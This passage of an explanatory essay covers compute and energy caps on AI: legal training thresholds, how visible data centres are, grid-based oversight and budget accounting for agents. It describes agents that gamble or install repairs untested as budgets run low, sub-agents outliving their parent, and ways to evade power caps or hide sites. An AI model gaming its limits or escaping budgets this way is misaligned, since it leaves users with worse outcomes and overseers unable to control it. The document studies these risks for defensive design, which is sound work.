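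An AI on that server would need 99 years to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation at which European law presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk. So it can't train a large successor there, or run thousands of copies of itself at a useful speed. The cap roughly limits which problems the AI can solve, but it doesn't limit how much harm the AI can do with a single forged prescription.

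### Thresholds in law

Omohundro's limits apply to a running system, whereas the main laws set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. A company that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties, but the laws don't cap the computation it may use.

The EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications), which places the model in the systemic-risk category. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarizes the resulting duties, which have applied since August 2025, in *The EU AI Act* (2024). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes their main requirements in *New York RAISE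 Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Training operations | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

In both states, the duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

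The EU presumes that a model above its computation threshold poses a systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a company may contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for international treaties that would set a strict limit on the computation used in training. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The thousandfold difference suggests that the proposals' writers either disagree about where the danger begins or want very different safety margins.

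### The case for counting operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the standard defence of using training computation to regulate AI. It correlates with a model's capabilities, and a regulator can measure it early and check it from outside. They recommend it as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, but not as the only basis for deciding which safety measures a model needs.

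A developer can estimate the total computation before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's recitals, companies should know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training on this scale takes considerable planning. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the model exists.

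Large-scale computation is also hard to hide. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human points out that software, unlike hardware, crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy. The next table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on how visible a site is, alongside the time it would need to reach 10^25 operations at the speed assumed for the server.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 | What an observer would see |
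|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | large cooling equipment, unusual for a building that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 289 days | chillers like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 100 kW | 7.9 years | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and nobody had tried to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips, and they can't rule out 100,000.

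A threshold of 10^25 operations is fairly easy to police for now, because a site small enough to escape notice, such as one with 1,000 chips, needs most of a year to reach it. If a treaty lowered the threshold to 10^24, the same site could exceed it in 29 days.

### How a fixed number loosens

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler also regard computation as an imperfect proxy for risk, but they disagree with Hooker about whether thresholds used as a filter catch enough of the dangerous models to be worth having.

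Developers have several ways to get more ability from less training. For example, they can distil a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is under 10^23, or less than three days of computation at the 1,000-chip site.

A model can also compute for longer when somebody uses it, for example by reasoning through more steps or by producing many answers and choosing the best. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 training operations to reach a certain capability, while a model that makes up the difference by computing more during use needs only 10^24. The second model would be below every threshold in the table of laws. The EU's threshold misses this extra computation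 because it counts only operations used for training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) offers a rough correction, which is to add the two kinds of computation on a logarithmic scale:

capability ≈ a × log(training operations) + b × log(operations during use)

If the weights a and b are equal, a hundredfold cut in training computation needs a hundredfold increase in computation during use to offset it. But when training ends, a regulator can't know how much computation the model will use later, because that depends on how customers use it. If the measure included this computation, the regulator could no longer calculate it in advance.

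A fixed budget can quickly become less restrictive as prices fall. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $1,000 will buy in two years what $169,000 buys today. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, so $100 paid for 250,000 questions instead of about 330.

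The energy used per task may fall more slowly than this cost, because prices also reflect competition, profit margins and what the chips cost. Two older estimates give a rough idea of the energy trend for training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Epoch AI estimated the same year that leading AI chips were becoming about 40% more energy-efficient annually.

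If both trends continued, the energy needed to train a model of a given ability would fall about fourfold a year. After two years, a fixed cap in kilowatt-hours would allow about 16 times as many such models to be trained, while a fixed cap on operations would allow only about 8 times as many, because better chips don't change the number of operations a task takes.

### Using the electricity grid

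A company can send a model abroad in minutes, but a 100-megawatt data centre is harder to move because it needs land, transformers and usually a grid connection. A 2026 proposal would therefore use the electricity sector as an extra layer of AI safety. Before connecting a very large site, a utility or regulator could require its owner to disclose whether it will train or run frontier models, and have independent auditors check the answer. Sites that met safety conditions could get power sooner, and every site would need a tested way to shut down in an emergency.

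Parts of a system for capping an AI's computation and electricity already exist for other purposes. The utility Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for customers who use at least 50 kilowatts to mine cryptocurrency, so it already asks what some customers use their computers for. The EU requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year.

A developer might get around a cap on electricity by building its own power station, since many more companies can generate electricity than can make advanced chips. It could also move to another country, split the work among smaller sites or describe the work as ordinary cloud computing. Cutting the power might shut down a hospital's records system along with the AI if both run in the same building.

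A power meter also doesn't show what the electricity is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a data centre, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials had identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, an average of about 75 each. Without the disclosure rule, a utility would have to inspect many innocent customers.

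The grid is therefore most useful against very large training runs and large fleets of running models. It offers little protection against a capable model on a single server. Switching off a data centre also doesn't recall messages already sent from it.

### What an agent does when its budget runs low

A cap can change the decisions of an agent that knows about it. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose budget b rises and falls with its rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. An outcome with reward R therefore changes its total by

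max(−b, R)

An agent with 10 points left can lose only 10, even if the person it works for loses 100. In the paper's example, an assistant has one reply and 10 points of a user's patience left.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Average for the user | Average for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | 7 | 8 |
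| Give a very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant gives the very detailed one. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 points to 1,000 makes no difference, because the assistant still can't lose more than 10. A bonus of more than 8 points for asking for detail would work. In general, the designer can rule out a bad outcome this way only if some available action shares no results with the risky ones.

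Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's attitude to risk depends on both its budget and the time left. With a large budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a lot of time left, it avoids risk, because it would lose all its later rewards if the budget ran out. It seeks risk when the budget is small and little time is left.

Five language models also faced a simple gamble. Each started with $1 and could choose a silver coin that always paid $1, or a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended if the money ran out. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an average final total of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver, because a player with $1 can lose only that $1.

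Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, which reason at length before answering, all chose gold when they could think without a limit. When the researchers told them to think as little as possible, all three chose silver, as did two models that don't reason this way. With ten rounds to play, every model chose silver. Limiting the models' thinking made them more cautious here, but apparently because they missed the better gamble. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and the models are now old.

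Unlike a budget that is refilled by success, an energy cap is fixed, but an agent can still have an incentive to gamble as it nears the limit. Suppose a maintenance agent has 3 kWh left. Testing a software repair takes 5 kWh, and installing it untested takes 1 kWh. If the agent scores only for finished repairs, it will install this one untested and leave others to deal with any failure. An auditor can look for this by checking whether skipped tests and failed repairs cluster in the last few per cent of the agent's energy allowance.

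### Setting the cap

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) suggests that budgets could be set in money, time, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or the probability of an irreversible error. The choice of unit for a cap on the AI's own resources depends partly on who has access to a meter.

| Unit | Who can measure it | What loosens a fixed cap |
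|---|---|---|
| Kilowatt-hours | whoever runs the server | more efficient chips or software |
| Operations | whoever runs the chips | more efficient software |
| Tokens | the provider and the customer | a model that does more with each token |
| Dollars | whoever pays the bill | lower prices |

Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report the tokens used by each request, but no provider he examined reports the energy. A customer who rents a model can therefore cap tokens or spending today, but not energy. A larger model could use much more energy for the same number of tokens.

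An operator usually needs to cap both power and total energy. A cap on power alone doesn't limit the energy used over time, while a cap on total energy alone allows a sudden burst, since a 1-megawatt site uses 100 kWh in six minutes. Providers already limit the rate of requests, but Ansari gives the limit for Anthropic's lowest paid tier as 50 a minute, which still allows 72,000 a day. If the energy allowance renews daily, an agent that is running low can wait until the next day, which should weaken its incentive to gamble.

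Many agents can start sub-agents to do part of the work. If each agent gets its own 100 kWh, an agent that starts ten others, each of which starts ten more, creates a group of 111 with a total allowance of 11,100 kWh. It is safer to take every new agent's allowance out of its parent's. A parent with 100 kWh that gives 30 to each of two sub-agents then has 40 left, and the total stays at 100 however many agents there are. Foster notes that sub-agents can outlive the agent that started them, so the rule has to remain in force after the parent stops.

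Foster argues that stopping an agent after it has exceeded its budget is too late, because it may already have run up a large bill or done something irreversible. The software should estimate what each action will use and block it before it runs if too little of the budget is left. He also wants agents to simplify their work as the budget runs down instead of failing abruptly. A robot needs to keep enough in reserve to put down whatever it is carrying.

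Blocking actions in advance requires accurate accounts, even if the computer crashes halfway through a job. Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, tested this in a simulation where a controlling agent trained a robot model to fold shirts. Their rule has to hold at every recorded step:

usage already settled + usage of unfinished work ≤ budget

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Finished jobs have used 80, an unfinished job is using 12, and 5 are reserved for the final evaluation, so the agent may start new work that needs at most 3 GPU-hours. If the accounts left out unfinished jobs, a job that crashed after using 12 GPU-hours would never be recorded, and the agent could use those hours again.

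Ma and Wu caused 240 crashes at chosen points. The system recovered the correct final result and the correct total every time, but in 30 cases it repeated a call to the program that plans the next step. The repeated calls did no harm in the simulation, but if one had been an order to transfer money, the payment might have gone out twice while the computing account still balanced. The experiment counted simulated GPU-hours, so it can't show that the account would match a real electricity meter. An operator can compare the two, and a meter reading higher than the account suggests that some work went unrecorded.

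A cap for a fixed model on a fixed server needs no regular revision, because the same energy continues to produce about the same amount of computation. The operator should review the cap after any change to the model, the chips or the tools the agent can use. A legal threshold also needs scheduled reviews, because it covers models that don't exist yet. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

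A threshold meant to pick out the few most capable models each year should rise as developers train with more computation, but one meant to keep a given dangerous ability out of reach has to fall. With the fourfold annual gain in energy efficiency, a cap of 100 kWh would have to drop to 25 kWh after one year and to about 6 kWh after two. A falling legal threshold also covers ever smaller sites, which are the hardest to find.
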